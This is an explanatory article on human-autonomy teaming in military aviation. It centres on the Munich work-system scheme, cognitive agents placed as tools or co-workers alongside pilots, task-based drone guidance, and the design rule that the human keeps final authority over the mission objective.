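# Human-autonomy teaming in which the human keeps final authority over the objective

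## Background: work, workers and tools in human-autonomy teaming

Human-autonomy teaming means people and highly automated agents working interdependently towards a common goal. The term comes from research on how people and machines work together. Much of that research concerns military aviation, where a pilot may fly with a software copilot or direct several drones from the cockpit. Engineers at the Bundeswehr University Munich developed a group of designs for aircraft and drone crews in which a software agent is part of the human's work role. The agent has information about the mission's purpose and pursues the mission without waiting for orders, but only the human may decide what the mission is.

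Pilots have flown with autopilots for decades, and *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) uses an example to explain why autonomy calls for the idea of a team. A pilot readily trusts an autopilot with his life because it performs a rigid function that he can easily verify. The same pilot would probably balk at a dangerous mission on which an autonomous drone replaced his trusted wingman. He would have to rely on the drone in situations that nobody had specified beforehand, and he would want to know what it was trying to achieve. Lyons and colleagues concede that the line between automation and autonomy depends on the observer, since both are deterministic machines. The Munich engineers also dislike the loose use of "autonomous systems". They keep "human-autonomy teaming" as the name of the field but call the software a cognitive agent, meaning a program that interprets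 a situation, forms goals, plans and acts.

### Supervisory control and its failures

Research on human-autonomy teaming started from an older arrangement, still the usual one, in which a person sets tasks and a machine executes them. Engineers call this supervisory control, and Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave the classic description of it. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain the name by analogy with a supervisor who gives general directives to subordinates, who translate them into detailed actions and report the results in summary form. In the strict sense, the human sets initial conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information from a computer that itself closes a control loop through sensors and effectors. For example, a pilot enters an altitude, and the autopilot keeps comparing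 it with the actual altitude and correcting the difference.

The supervisor's work is a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene if necessary, and learn from the experience so as to plan better. Supervisors monitor and make small adjustments at very short intervals, but feed the lessons of experience back into planning only over long ones. Sheridan and Hennessy describe this work as more intermittent than continuous and more cognitive than manual. In *Automation*, Sheridan lists erratic mental workload and misplaced trust among the ways automation alienates people from their work. Later research has confirmed both problems and found that supervisors also lose track of what is going on.

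Researchers call that third problem a loss of situation awareness. Awareness here means seeing the state of a system, understanding it and predicting what comes next. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how automation erodes it. Operators who control an industrial plant by hand keep in mind a running set of predictions and decisions about the process, which takes time to build up. They sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the plant. Operators who have only been monitoring lack this picture when an alarm sounds, and must act quickly on minimal information. Their manual skills have also faded from disuse, just when a fault calls for unusual actions and more skill than average. They cannot easily stay aware by watching more closely, either. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people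 could not keep effective visual attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour.

A recent experiment shows the effect over much shorter periods. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had twelve volunteers watch a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes. Whenever the simulated autopilot made a significant change to altitude, speed, heading or flaps, the volunteers had to judge whether the change went in the same direction as the previous one. The gap between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds, and short gaps were far more frequent than long ones, so volunteers could not infer from a long wait that a change was due. They reacted more slowly when they had to respond less often, which is striking given that the longest wait was about a minute and a half. We cannot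 estimate from twelve people applying an artificial rule how much slower an airline crew would be.

Accidents are harder to interpret. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, cite the American Patriot missile system, which has a history of friendly fire and "ghost" targets. After an investigation, the US Army admitted that operators commonly lost situation awareness of the aircraft they were tracking. It also admitted to missing training standards and unclear procedures, so the accidents cannot be attributed to supervision alone.

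Excessive trust makes the loss of awareness worse. Psychologists call it complacency when a person monitors an automated system less often than the job requires and a failure follows. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency affects experts as well as novices and is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

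Bainbridge also identified a problem that better discipline would not solve. Designers install the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. The operator cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can at most judge, at some higher level, whether its decisions look acceptable. If the designers chose the computer because human judgement was inadequate to the task, it is unclear how far the operator's judgement of those decisions can be trusted.

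Automation can also change workload unevenly. Human factors researchers call automation "clumsy" when it helps while there is little to do and gets in the way when there is a lot. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* warns that automation can increase a person's workload when it is already at its peak. For instance, a late change of runway may require a crew to reprogram the flight computer during the approach. The airline pilots Wiener (1989) surveyed were generally enthusiastic about flying advanced aircraft, but had mixed feelings about how automation affected workload and errors. In a simulator comparison, crews of the MD-88, a DC-9 derivative with a computerised cockpit, rated their workload higher than crews of the traditional DC-9 did. The small differences in performance also favoured the DC-9.

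This also applies outside cockpits. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) finds the same research relevant to people who oversee AI coding agents. Such an agent interprets what the user wants, chooses a command and runs it, and the user sees all three steps as one message in a chat window.

### The vicious circle

Schulte, Meitinger and Onken argued in 2009 that automating more of the job when a supervisor cannot keep up adds to the problem, and they called the result a vicious circle. When automation takes over part of the human's work, the human moves up to supervise it. As the machines gain authority and become more complex, supervising them becomes more burdensome and more remote from the work itself. This creates demand for still more automation, and the human moves further up again. Their example was a military pilot who controls several drones while flying his own aircraft. With conventional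 automation, he would have to select modes and enter command values for each drone in turn, which they expected would inevitably lead to errors and declining performance.

Other writers describe a similar spiral driven by loss of skill. *Flight rules for clinical AI* describes aviation's "automation paradox", in which automation erodes pilots' skills and awareness, creating a need for more automation. Tsamados and colleagues add that organisations tend to treat an operator's failure to intervene in time as a reason to automate further. The Munich version does not depend on skills decaying, because even a pilot in perfect practice would face more machines, and harder ones to understand, each time the cycle repeats. It is a conceptual argument, though, which the 2009 paper supports with a diagram and a reading of the history of mechanisation but no measurements of its own. The evidence for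 the individual links comes mostly from studies like those above.

A subordinate machine handles only the sub-task the human gives it, so it cannot detect when the human has misjudged the mission as a whole. Schulte, Meitinger and Onken therefore proposed that some of the new automation work alongside the human, with full knowledge of the mission's purpose, and help supervise the rest. This would give the pilot one more complicated machine to deal with, but they argued that he would cooperate with it, much as he would with a second crew member, rather than supervise it as he does the others.

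### Work process and work system

Schulte, Donath and Lange set out the current version of that vocabulary in 2016, defining the work before the machinery. A *work process* is the goal-directed joint activity of people and machines. A *work objective*, meaning the mission or purpose of the work, starts and defines the process, and usually comes as an instruction, order or command. The process uses supplies such as fuel, along with information from its surroundings, to act on an object and produce an effect in the world.

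An airline flight illustrates the scheme. The object of the process is the passengers, whom the flight transports. The objective comes from a second process, airline dispatching, which therefore stands above the flight in a hierarchy. Dispatching assigns the flight, provides supplementary information and receives reports on the status of the flight and the aircraft. Air traffic control is a third process and runs in parallel with the flight. Controllers follow the aircraft on radar and exchange requests and clearances with the crew. They can affect the flight a great deal by refusing a climb or delaying a landing, but they do not give it its objective.

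Where the designer draws the boundary of the work process determines whether the objective is set outside the process or within it. If the process is a single flight, the destination comes from outside and the crew's job is to get there, but if it is the whole airline, choosing the destination is part of the process. For this reason, Schulte, Donath and Lange regard defining the objective as the most critical step, though they admit it is hard.

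The *work system* is the set of people and machines that carries out a work process. It has two roles, the worker and the tools. The *worker* knows, understands and pursues the work objective on its own initiative, and breaks it down into tasks. The *tools* act only on tasks they receive from the worker. On an airliner, the two pilots are the worker, and the aircraft and its autopilot are tools. The classification doesn't depend on sophistication, so a drone that plans its own route to a reconnaissance area is still a tool if it does so because the worker assigned it that area. People can never be tools, so if one crew directs another, the designer has to describe two work processes, one above the other.

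Before 2016, the group called the worker the "operating force", the tools "operation-supporting means", and a cognitive agent an "artificial cognitive unit". The work system is an older concept, which Onken adapted to flight guidance from a German handbook of work study.

Schulte, Donath and Lange say that a work system cannot exist without a human worker. Part of their reasoning is that tools act only when given tasks, so a collection of tools with nobody to task them would never begin the work and would be a mere technical artefact with no purpose. This shows that a work system needs a worker, but not yet that the worker must include a human, because they also allow a cognitive agent in the worker role, where it too must pursue the objective on its own initiative.

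Schulte, Meitinger and Onken (2009) consider an agent that takes over everything the crew does. If it can also assign itself an objective, it is a fully autonomous artefact, which they refuse to build on ethical and practical grounds. If it cannot, somebody else has to give it one, and the agent is a tool in a larger work system with a human in the worker role. An aircraft with nobody on board therefore still has a human worker in the larger work system. The claim that a work system always has a human worker is a stipulation, so no machine, however capable, could refute it. In practice, the claim makes the designer identify the person who gives a machine its purpose.

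### The rule

When a cognitive agent shares the worker role with a human, the two may disagree about the objective. Schulte, Donath and Lange always give the human worker the final authority to decide, and the agent "shall not be given the authority to define or even question" the work objective. The word "shall" marks this as a design requirement rather than a finding about which arrangement works best. They justify reserving the objective to the human only with a passing reference to "ethical and other reasons".

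The 2009 paper already included the first half of the restriction, reserving the definition of the overall objective for the human operator, but it did not require the agent to refrain from questioning that objective. This second requirement is considerably stronger, since most captains would consider a human copilot who never questioned the purpose of a flight a poor one.

The human's final authority is the right to settle what the objective is within the work system, including when the human and the agent disagree about it. In the airline example, dispatch gives the pilots their mission, and the pilots still answer to dispatch.

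The rule's origins bear on how widely it applies. Bundeswehr University Munich traces its research to Sheridan's supervisory control and dates the first comprehensive description of its approach, in which agents can take either role, to a 2010 monograph. The 2016 paper concerns vehicle guidance, and Schulte and Donath (2019), in *Human-autonomy teaming*, name military manned and unmanned vehicles as the primary field of application. In that field, objectives normally come down a chain of command, and any crew member has limited standing to dispute them. A hospital or software company may assign objectives far less formally, and there the rule would need a justification that does not depend on military practice.

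## The agent among the tools and the agent in the worker's role

Engineers can put a cognitive agent among a work system's tools or in its worker role. An agent among the tools carries out tasks the worker gives it, as an agent aboard a drone does when a pilot orders it to reconnoitre a road. An agent in the worker role works alongside the human and takes on the worker's attributes, so it has to pursue the whole work objective without waiting for a task. The Munich group calls a design that uses both placements dual-mode cognitive automation.

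An agent among the tools can still show some initiative. *Variable Automationsgrade in der UAV-Missionsführung* (Rudnick, 2024), a Munich doctoral thesis on guiding drones at different levels of automation, describes a drone agent that may decide and optimise whatever its order left open but does nothing for the mission between orders. Rudnick accepted this limit partly because it made the agent easier to build. He also expected crews to accept the agent more readily if the line of delegation was clear.

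An agent can be a tool or a worker regardless of how much machinery it controls. Schulte, Meitinger and Onken compare some agents in the worker's role to a harbour pilot, who advises a ship's captain on the way to the dock but never handles the rudder. Such an agent has all the information the crew has, including the objective, but may be unable to steer anything. A drone's agent, by contrast, can fly the whole aircraft and still be a tool. The 2009 paper calls it desirable in principle to put as much automation as possible in the worker's role, but concedes that some jobs do not allow this, such as having a team of drones search an area with little human intervention.

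### The cognitive process

Agents in both roles can share one architecture, which the Munich engineers call the cognitive process. They modelled it on human information processing so that the software could handle situations for which nobody had written a response. Meitinger and Schulte (2009), in *Human-UAV Co-operation Based on Artificial Cognition*, explain this aim using three levels of human performance. An experienced helicopter pilot hovers without thinking about it, and follows rules when working through a checklist before departure. When the tactical situation and the aircraft's resources both change unexpectedly, he has no habit or rule to follow, so he has to work out what matters and make a plan. Engineers can build the first two abilities into a machine fairly easily, and the cognitive process is meant to supply the third.

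The software uses *a priori knowledge*, which developers write before the mission, and *situational knowledge*, which it builds up while it runs. At each step it combines the two and adds the result to its situational knowledge. The table shows these steps for a simple case from the 2009 paper, in which a drone meets another aircraft at the same altitude.

| Step | Supplied by the developer | Formed during the mission | In the example |
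|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Interfaces to sensors and data links | Input data | Positions and altitudes of both aircraft |
| Interpretation | Environment models: the concepts available to the agent | Beliefs about the situation | There is a danger of collision |
| Goal determination | Desires: every goal the agent could pursue, and when each applies | Active goals | Avoid the collision |
| Planning | Action alternatives, with their preconditions and effects | A plan | Evade |
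| Scheduling | Instruction models: how to operate the equipment | Instructions | Commands to the flight controls |
| Action | Interfaces to the equipment | A change in the world | The drone moves out of the way |

The program runs each step as the situation requires, not necessarily in strict order. A "desire" here is only a stored description of a goal together with the conditions that activate it.

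Meitinger and Schulte trace one such activation in a team of two attacking agents. One agent has committed itself to destroying two targets, while the other has no task. From these commitments, the idle agent infers that its own workload is low and its partner's is high. Its developers gave it a desire called "balance workload", which becomes an active goal whenever one team member has little to do and another has a lot. The agent can now pursue this goal by offering to take over either target. It picks one using stored selection knowledge and opens a dialogue with its partner. Once it has taken over the target, both workloads count as medium and the goal lapses. The agent can infer a machine's workload from its number of tasks, but Meitinger and Schulte note that human team members would require a more elaborate model.

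Active goals can also conflict. In another test, a simulated drone was flying home through the range of an anti-aircraft missile site that had shut down but could switch on again at any moment. The agent had no single action that served both goals. It could turn away from the site or fly home by a route planned without regard to the threat. As the drone moved, the agent kept re-ranking the two goals, turning away from the site several times and resuming its route in between. Nobody had programmed this manoeuvre, but it largely satisfied both goals, though a specialised route-planning algorithm could have produced a better path.

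The work objective enters this process from outside. The drones in the 2009 paper receive a mission order as a message, so the order is input data. The agent represents the order and its tasks, compares the resources the tasks need with its own, and accepts or refuses. If it accepts, it enters a commitment, and a desire to comply with commitments produces concrete goals, such as reaching an attack position. It drops the commitment when it has accomplished the mission or when the situation changes and makes the mission unachievable. These drones were tools, so they received only the part of the work that their commander gave them. By definition, an agent in the worker's role would have to receive the crew's whole objective.

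Each mission therefore has new content, but the agent's disposition to pursue missions comes from the developer. The agent can activate, rank and abandon goals from its stock of desires, but it cannot add new desires to that stock. This lets people inspect the agent's possible goals before it flies. It also requires developers to foresee every kind of goal the agent might need, though not the situations in which it will pursue them.

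### Six ways to arrange humans and agents

Schulte, Donath and Lange illustrate the two placements with six configurations. The starting point is an ordinary flight deck, where two pilots share the work of operating the aircraft without a cognitive agent. Each of the other five configurations addresses either a shortage of people for the work or the errors people make when they supervise a lot of automation.

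If an operator needs help, the designer can place an agent between the human and the equipment to perform tasks that another crew member would otherwise do. This can reduce the crew, for example from two pilots to one, or let the same person control more equipment. For one person to guide several drones, the designer can give each drone its own agent, but the human must then task each agent separately and coordinate the drones. In the next configuration, the agents coordinate among themselves and the human directs them as a team. *Single-Seat Cockpit-Based Management of Multiple UCAVs Using On-Board Cognitive Agents* (Gangl, Lettl and Schulte, 2013) develops such a concept for a fighter pilot who manages multiple armed drones from the cockpit without a second crew member.

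Meitinger and Schulte tested cooperating drone agents with five experienced military aircrew, who each flew a simulated attack mission with one or three drones. In some runs the human attacked the target, and in others they suppressed the air defences around it. The researchers expected one drone to be manageable and three to overload the crew member, but average workload stayed between 31 and 56 per cent on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. Changing the human's role from attack to suppression raised workload as much as adding two drones did. Five people are too few to establish how many drones a pilot can handle, and the interviews afterwards were perhaps more useful than the scores. They pointed to a need for more abstract commands, a choice of how detailed to make them, fewer messages from the machines, and an electronic assistant to keep the human informed about the team and its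 tasks.

All the delegating configurations give the human more automation, or more complex automation, to supervise, which can lead to the problems Bainbridge described. Schulte, Donath and Lange therefore include a configuration in which an agent joins the human in the worker's role and both use conventional tools. The agent might direct the pilot's attention to something urgent, or take over part of the work when the pilot has too much to do. Brüggenwirth, Strenzke and colleagues (2010), in *A Generic Cognitive System Architecture Applied to the UAV Flight Guidance Domain*, recommend that such systems share work with the operator much as a second human operator would.

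In the last of the six configurations, a human delegates to an agent among the tools while another agent, in the worker's role, assists with the job as a whole. The six are examples, and larger crews and teams allow many more. Sachsenhauser and Schulte (2023), in *Concept of a Cognitive Agent Supporting Collaboration in Human Teams*, describe an assistant distributed across the cockpits of several fighter pilots, each of whom may be managing their own drones. It observes every pilot, keeps a shared picture of the team's activities, pending tasks and spare mental capacity, and intervenes to support their teamwork. They were still building the laboratory prototype when they published the concept.

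### A helicopter crew with three drones

Rudnick's thesis applies the combined configuration to an unarmed military transport helicopter. One pilot flies it while the commander, in the same cockpit, guides three reconnaissance drones. The work objective is to carry out transport missions safely and quickly. The drones scout the route ahead, look for landing sites and watch over operations on the ground, so the helicopter can set out at short notice without waiting for somebody else's reconnaissance.

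The worker consists of the two pilots and an associate system. The associate pursues the transport mission on its own initiative and, like the pilots, can operate the helicopter and the drones. It also watches the crew so that it can support them when needed. The tools are the helicopter, the three drones and the agent aboard each drone. Rudnick permanently assigns the humans to turn the mission objective into tasks and to coordinate with other aircraft and forces. The machines always handle flight control and camera stabilisation. Either side can do the work in between, such as planning a route or searching an area. The machine normally does it, and the commander steps in when needed.

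The commander directs the drones by *task-based guidance*, which means that he orders a result and leaves the agent to work out the flying. Dudek and Schulte (2022), in *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*, break a task down into four components:

- an action, such as reconnaissance
- a target, which they represent as a point, a moving point, a line or an area
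- success criteria, which the action sometimes implies
- optional constraints, such as a time limit or a camera angle

The order must also determine which drone will do the job and when, though software can help with the choice.

Suppose the commander wants to know whether a valley is safe to fly through. He selects the route on his map and orders a drone to reconnoitre it. He can also specify how important it is that the enemy not notice the drone. German pilots of the Heron drone told Rudnick that they distinguish three levels: detection is acceptable, to be avoided, or to be avoided at any cost. In practice, a level translates into a minimum distance from the target and a direction of approach that accounts for wind and engine noise. The agent plans the flight to the valley, a path along it that satisfies the chosen level, and the camera's movements.

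Before the drone carries out the task, the agent shows the commander its plan on the map. When zoomed out, he sees only the task, and as he zooms in he sees the sub-tasks and then the exact flight path. If new circumstances endanger the plan, the agent reports the problem. Dudek and Schulte propose feedback throughout the task. When the pilot enters an order, the agent checks that it is feasible and offers alternatives if it is not. During the flight, it can display what the drone is doing and why, and warn if success becomes unlikely. At the end, it reports success or failure and perhaps the resources used. Dudek and Schulte derived this list by analysing the delegation process and had not yet tested how the different types of feedback affect performance.

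Earlier trials of task-based guidance showed that one person could direct up to three drones, but that orders alone left too little flexibility when problems came up. Two accidents described by Rudnick show why the choice of controls is difficult. In 2016 a drone on a test flight in Belgium briefly lost its radio link and went into an emergency mode. Its operators needed to intervene after contact returned, but they had no way to cancel the mode. A second fault sent the drone about 110 nautical miles in the wrong direction, and it ran out of fuel and crashed in northern France. In 1999, by contrast, a Global Hawk drone accelerated to 155 knots while taxiing and left the runway. Somebody had programmed that speed by mistake, and the automation carried out the input when it should have checked it.

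Rudnick's solution, *guided access*, lets the commander adjust details such as waypoints, altitude or the camera, but only after he has given the drone a task and only through the resulting plan. If he could go directly to the autopilot, the agent would have no information about his goal and might work against him. With the task on record, the agent can warn him that a hand-drawn path crosses a forbidden zone or puts the reconnaissance at risk. It can also carry on sensibly if the radio link fails. German military pilots tried the system in a helicopter simulator. A separate experiment compared guided and unrestricted access using a real drone controlled from the ground. Rudnick concluded that guided access contributes to better mission performance, mainly by making control more flexible and helping to avoid errors.

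Guided access has a weakness that comes from the agent's place among the tools. If no available task fits what the commander wants, he has to enter one that does not fit, and the agent will then try to help him carry out the wrong task. The same happens if he gives the wrong order. Rudnick acknowledges that his concept cannot solve this in principle, and suggests a higher-level assistance system that could recognise the commander's intention and propose a suitable task. In the valley example, the drone's agent may find the safest way to inspect the valley without detecting that the helicopter no longer needs to fly through it. The associate system could at least detect the mismatch, because it can compare the order with the transport mission.

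Dudek and Schulte blur this division a little. They suggest that the drone's side could also give feedback when a task does not fit the mission objectives, which would require the software to have information about the objective as well as its own task. This check alone would not make the agent a worker, since a worker must also pursue the objective unprompted. But it suggests that knowledge of the objective is a poor test of an agent's role, and that a better test is whether the agent acts on that knowledge without an order.

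### From CASSY to language models

The Munich researchers built agents that worked beside pilots well before they had settled this vocabulary. An early one, CASSY (the Cockpit Assistant System), supported airline pilots flying by instruments. It was flight-tested in 1994, and the group describes it as the world's first prototype of its kind. CAMA, the Crew Assistant Military Aircraft, followed in the late 1990s. It could analyse the tactical situation and replan a mission, and it adapted its dialogue with the pilot to the situation to balance his workload.

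Both systems compared the pilot's actions with a model of his expected actions, and used the differences to infer his intentions and detect errors. They also used adaptive speech recognition to manage spoken dialogue. In 2009, Schulte, Meitinger and Onken classed both systems as agents in the worker role, but added that neither fully followed their later, stricter design philosophy.

Language models offer a much more flexible way to conduct such a dialogue, and the Munich institute has begun to use them. In May 2025, Künzel, Shillig, Jamakatel and Schulte presented a dialogue system based on a language model for assisting helicopter pilots, according to Universität der Bundeswehr München's *Publikationen*. CASSY and CAMA were also meant to assist pilots. To be part of the worker, a system must follow the mission and speak up unasked. A program that only answers a pilot's questions about the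 weather is a tool, however fluent it is. Other work by the institute in 2025 addresses an ability the worker role requires, recognising what the pilot is doing and which plan and goal he is pursuing.

Elsewhere, language models have mostly done work that the Munich scheme would place among the tools. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) presents a system that turns instructions in ordinary language into short-, medium- and long-range drone missions, starting with a language model that parses the instruction. This is close to task-based guidance, except that the pilot can phrase the task freely instead of choosing it from a menu. FRAMe, a flight planner described in *End-to-End LLM Flight Planning with RAG-based Memory and Multi-modal Coach Agent*, aims for plans that match the operator's preferences as well as respecting the mission's constraints. It combines a language model that drafts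 the route with a second, "coach" agent and a searchable memory. With four different language models as planner, the full system produced more valid plans than versions without the coach or the memory. With the best planner, 93.8 per cent of plans were valid overall, and 99 per cent on easy scenarios.

A developer can read through the stored desires of a Munich agent and see every goal it could adopt. A language model that replaced the agent's hand-written cognitive process would have no such list, so designers would have to restrict its goals in other ways, such as by giving it instructions or using a conventional program to check its plans.

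*Contextualised generative AI in system of systems modelling* (Lovaco, 2025) evaluates a language model as the incident commander in a simulated wildfire. A human would normally do this job, and designers of such simulations usually represent it with rigid decision rules. People use the simulation to work out what firefighting aircraft should be able to do, so the model is one of their design tools even though it commands the simulated response.

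## Hierarchical and heterarchical relationships

An agent's place in the work system determines its relationship to the human. In a *hierarchical relationship*, one party assigns tasks and supervises, and the other carries them out. Schulte, Donath and Lange hold that the worker always has this relationship with the tools. In a *heterarchical relationship*, two parties pursue the same work objective as partners, and neither simply assigns tasks to the other. Schulte and colleagues describe the relationship between a human and a cognitive agent that share the worker role as heterarchical.

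Information flows both ways in hierarchical and heterarchical relationships, so a human and an agent can communicate extensively without being partners. A drone's agent may report that an order is infeasible and suggest alternatives, but it is still a subordinate. Mutual influence is not enough for a partnership either, since a flight crew and air traffic controllers negotiate constantly but pursue different objectives.

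### Which combinations the scheme allows

The 2016 paper covers the pairs that humans, cognitive agents and conventional tools can form. In the table, "above" means one party directs the other, and "beside" means they are partners.

| Combination | Allowed? | Example or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human above tool | Yes | A pilot sets an autopilot |
| Human above agent | Yes | A pilot orders a drone's agent to reconnoitre a road |
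| Human beside agent in the worker role | Yes | A pilot flies with an associate system |
| Human above or beside human | Yes | Relevant to larger crews, and a source of design metaphors |
| Agent above or beside agent | Yes | Drones divide up a search area |
| Agent above tool | Yes | A drone's agent operates its autopilot |
| Agent above human | No | The designers decline to consider it |
| Tool above human or agent | No | A tool acts only on tasks it receives |
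| Tool beside human or agent | No | A tool does not pursue the work objective |
| Human beside agent among the tools | No | Worker and tools always form a hierarchy |

Schulte, Donath and Lange say little about why they exclude the last four. They reject partnerships with conventional tools "for obvious reasons", and do not want to consider an agent above a human or a tool above either. Most of the exclusions follow from their definitions. A tool that handed out tasks on its own initiative would no longer be a tool, and an agent among the tools cannot be the human's partner, because a partner would have to be in the worker role.

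The ban on placing an agent above a human, by contrast, is a design decision. The scheme never counts people as tools, but it lets a human and an agent share the worker role, and the definition of a worker doesn't prevent the agent from assigning tasks to the human. Software already assigns jobs to delivery couriers, for example. The Munich scheme could describe that software as a tool in a higher work process, in which managers use it to set the couriers' objectives. The couriers would still take instructions from a program, but the designer would have to identify the people responsible for it.

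### Shared and separate goals

Schulte, Meitinger and Onken distinguished supervision from cooperation by comparing goals. Partners have a common objective, whereas a supervisor and the machine he supervises may have different and sometimes incompatible goals. For example, a commander might order a drone to inspect a landing site without being detected. If the drone takes a long detour to stay hidden, it serves its own task well but delays the helicopter waiting for the result. An associate system would have to weigh the delay against the risk, because its objective is the whole transport mission.

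Two parties must share an objective to be partners in this sense, but sharing one is not enough. A sergeant and a private may both want to hold a bridge, yet they are still superior and subordinate. Whether parties count as partners also depends on which goal the designer has in mind. Several drones can cooperate as partners on a search while all of them are subordinate to the pilot who ordered it.

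The 2009 paper therefore requires team members to do more than share a goal. It adopts four principles from Charles Billings's work on human-centred automation and extends them to teams with several humans and agents. Every member must be actively involved, keep the others informed, monitor them and know what they intend. Because members monitor one another, each must also be predictable. The associate checks the pilot, as CASSY and CAMA did, and the pilot also checks the associate.

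### How partners coordinate

A pilot and an associate system can both give orders to the same drone, so they could easily send it to two places at once. To explain how partners avoid this, Schulte, Meitinger and Onken use a formula that Jennings (1996), in *Coordination Techniques for Distributed Artificial Intelligence*, proposed for groups of software agents:

Coordination = commitments + conventions + social conventions + local reasoning

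The plus signs only list the components. A *commitment* is a pledge to follow a course of action, and it ties up the resources that the action needs. Commitments make agents predictable, so others can plan around them. A *convention* specifies when an agent should reconsider a commitment and what it should do then. In one example, the agent drops a commitment once it has fulfilled it, can no longer fulfil it or has lost the reason for making it. A *social convention* specifies how an agent should behave towards the others when its commitments change, in particular whom it must tell. *Local reasoning* is each agent's own thinking about its actions and the related actions of others.

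Suppose a pilot is flying a transport helicopter with an associate system. The pilot has undertaken to choose a landing site, and the associate is monitoring fuel and guiding a drone. Fog closes in, and the pilot has to concentrate on flying by hand. The two could reallocate the task as follows:

1. The associate notices that the pilot has stopped working on the landing site and estimates that he will not finish in time. It checks its own commitments and finds that it can do the job (local reasoning).
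2. The pilot's commitment is now due for review, because he probably cannot keep it (convention).
3. The associate does not silently take over. It offers to choose the site, and the pilot accepts (social convention).
4. The pilot drops the task and the associate takes it on (commitments). The associate later reports the site it has chosen, or that it has failed to find one.

Neither party has given an order. If the associate had skipped the third step, the two might have chosen different sites. If it had made the offer but the pilot had not replied, each might have assumed that the other was choosing. The 2009 paper addresses this with a fixed protocol for requests, in which the recipient must accept or refuse and, if it accepts, report the outcome. People take shortcuts and repeat themselves, so the software must also handle a pilot who does not follow the protocol.

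Partners cannot avoid such exchanges by sharing everything they know. Jennings points out that when one member of a search team finds the missing object, only that member briefly knows the search is over. For joint work, he therefore requires each member to tell all the others when its commitment to the common goal changes, or when it decides to pursue that goal alone. When agents depend on each other more loosely, he allows some changes to go unreported, because constant updates would overload the recipients. Agents face a similar trade-off in how often to reconsider their commitments. Jennings cites experiments by Kinny and Georgeff in which agents that never reconsidered did better than cautious ones, although more elaborate conventions for reconsidering became more useful when conditions changed quickly.

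Jennings argues for the formula by restating three common coordination methods in its terms: organisational structures, exchanges of information about priorities, and joint planning. Since organisational structures include hierarchies, the formula also describes how a superior and a subordinate coordinate. Partners handle proposals differently. In Jennings's account, an agent's response to a proposal depends on its own preferences and on the relative authority of the two agents. If one agent can force the other to accept, they do not need to negotiate.

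### Where the word comes from

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch introduced "heterarchy" in its modern sense to describe preferences. McCulloch (1945), in *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets*, considered an organism that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single scale of value can represent these choices. If each option had a number v for its value, the preferences would require

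v(A) > v(B) > v(C) > v(A),

and A would have to be worth more than itself. In a hierarchy of values, by contrast, one end ranks above all the others, and anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

McCulloch showed that a nervous system of just six neurons could produce a circular preference. He treated each purposive activity as a closed loop of nerve signals, and a preference as a connection through which one loop inhibits another. Loops in a strict order of dominance can be drawn on a flat sheet without lines crossing. Drawing a circular preference requires either one crossing or a doughnut-shaped surface. McCulloch concluded that circular preferences, which observers had seen as merely inconsistent, can show a higher order of consistency.

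Arbib notes in *A Note on a Heterarchy of Values* that the dictionary defined heterarchy as the rule of an alien. McCulloch's different usage nevertheless spread through cybernetics as a name for structures that look hierarchical but should not be treated as such. In 1972 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert stressed the importance of heterarchical control in problem-solving programs, in which subroutines could call one another instead of all being controlled by a master routine. The anthropologist Carole Crumley applied the idea to societies, and the sociologist David Stark applied it to companies that run on several organising principles at once. In Crumley's general definition, given in the Independent Media Institute's *Rethinking Rank and Privilege in Human Societies* (2025), the elements of a heterarchy are unranked, or could be ranked in many ways depending on what the system requires.

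The Munich engineers keep the idea that no single ranking covers all the work. The pilot may lead on one task and the associate on another, and they can swap. The engineers drop the circular preferences, which have no counterpart in the cockpit. They also drop some of the flexibility in Crumley's definition, because the pilot always has final authority over the work objective.

### A hierarchy under another name?

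A sceptic could argue that this fixed ranking makes the relationship hierarchical, because if the human wins every disagreement about the objective, the agent is a partner only for as long as the human agrees with it. The human could also extend this authority to most other disagreements by presenting them as disputes about the objective. For example, if the associate wants to fly around a storm and the pilot wants to fly through it, the pilot can say that the mission is to arrive by noon.

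The usual argument for combining hierarchy with partnership is that people can be ranked in one respect and work as partners in others. An essay on heterarchy published by Resilience gives the example of a club whose members have equal standing as members, although senior ones have a privileged role in decisions. On this view, the human pilot's higher rank applies to the objective, while the pilot and the autonomous associate can each take the initiative and give the other tasks. The associate can start work without being asked, offer to take over a task, or ask the pilot to do something it cannot do itself.

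In an airline crew, the captain commands the aircraft, but the two pilots usually take turns flying it. When the first officer is flying, the captain typically handles the radio, reads out checklists and moves the flaps when the first officer asks. Each watches the other for mistakes. Someone who heard only their requests to each other might not be able to tell who was in command.

However, the captain's authority extends well beyond the destination. United States aviation rules make the pilot in command the final authority on the operation of the aircraft, so the captain can overrule the first officer on flaps as well as the landing site. The crew shows that close cooperation can exist under a very broad hierarchy, but it is a poor example of a ranking that applies only to the objective.

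The 2009 paper compares a harbour pilot to an assistant with no controls of its own. In this comparison, the pilot pursues the ship's objective without steering, whereas an ordinary subordinate operates equipment on someone else's instructions. Real harbour pilots often do more than this. They may give steering orders directly to the crew, while the ship's master remains in command and can overrule them. A person can therefore direct much of the work without having final authority, and can greatly influence the route without ever steering.

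How far the reply succeeds depends on what the human's final authority covers. The 2016 paper bars the agent from defining or questioning the objective and immediately afterward gives the human "the final authority" to decide, which suggests that the authority concerns the objective. The 2009 paper reserves "high-end decisions" for the human, which could cover more. If the human can overrule the agent on every task, he can turn his partner into a subordinate at any time, and the partnership is a style of working within a hierarchy. If he has final authority only over the objective, the two negotiate everything else, and the relationship is partly heterarchical in Crumley's sense.

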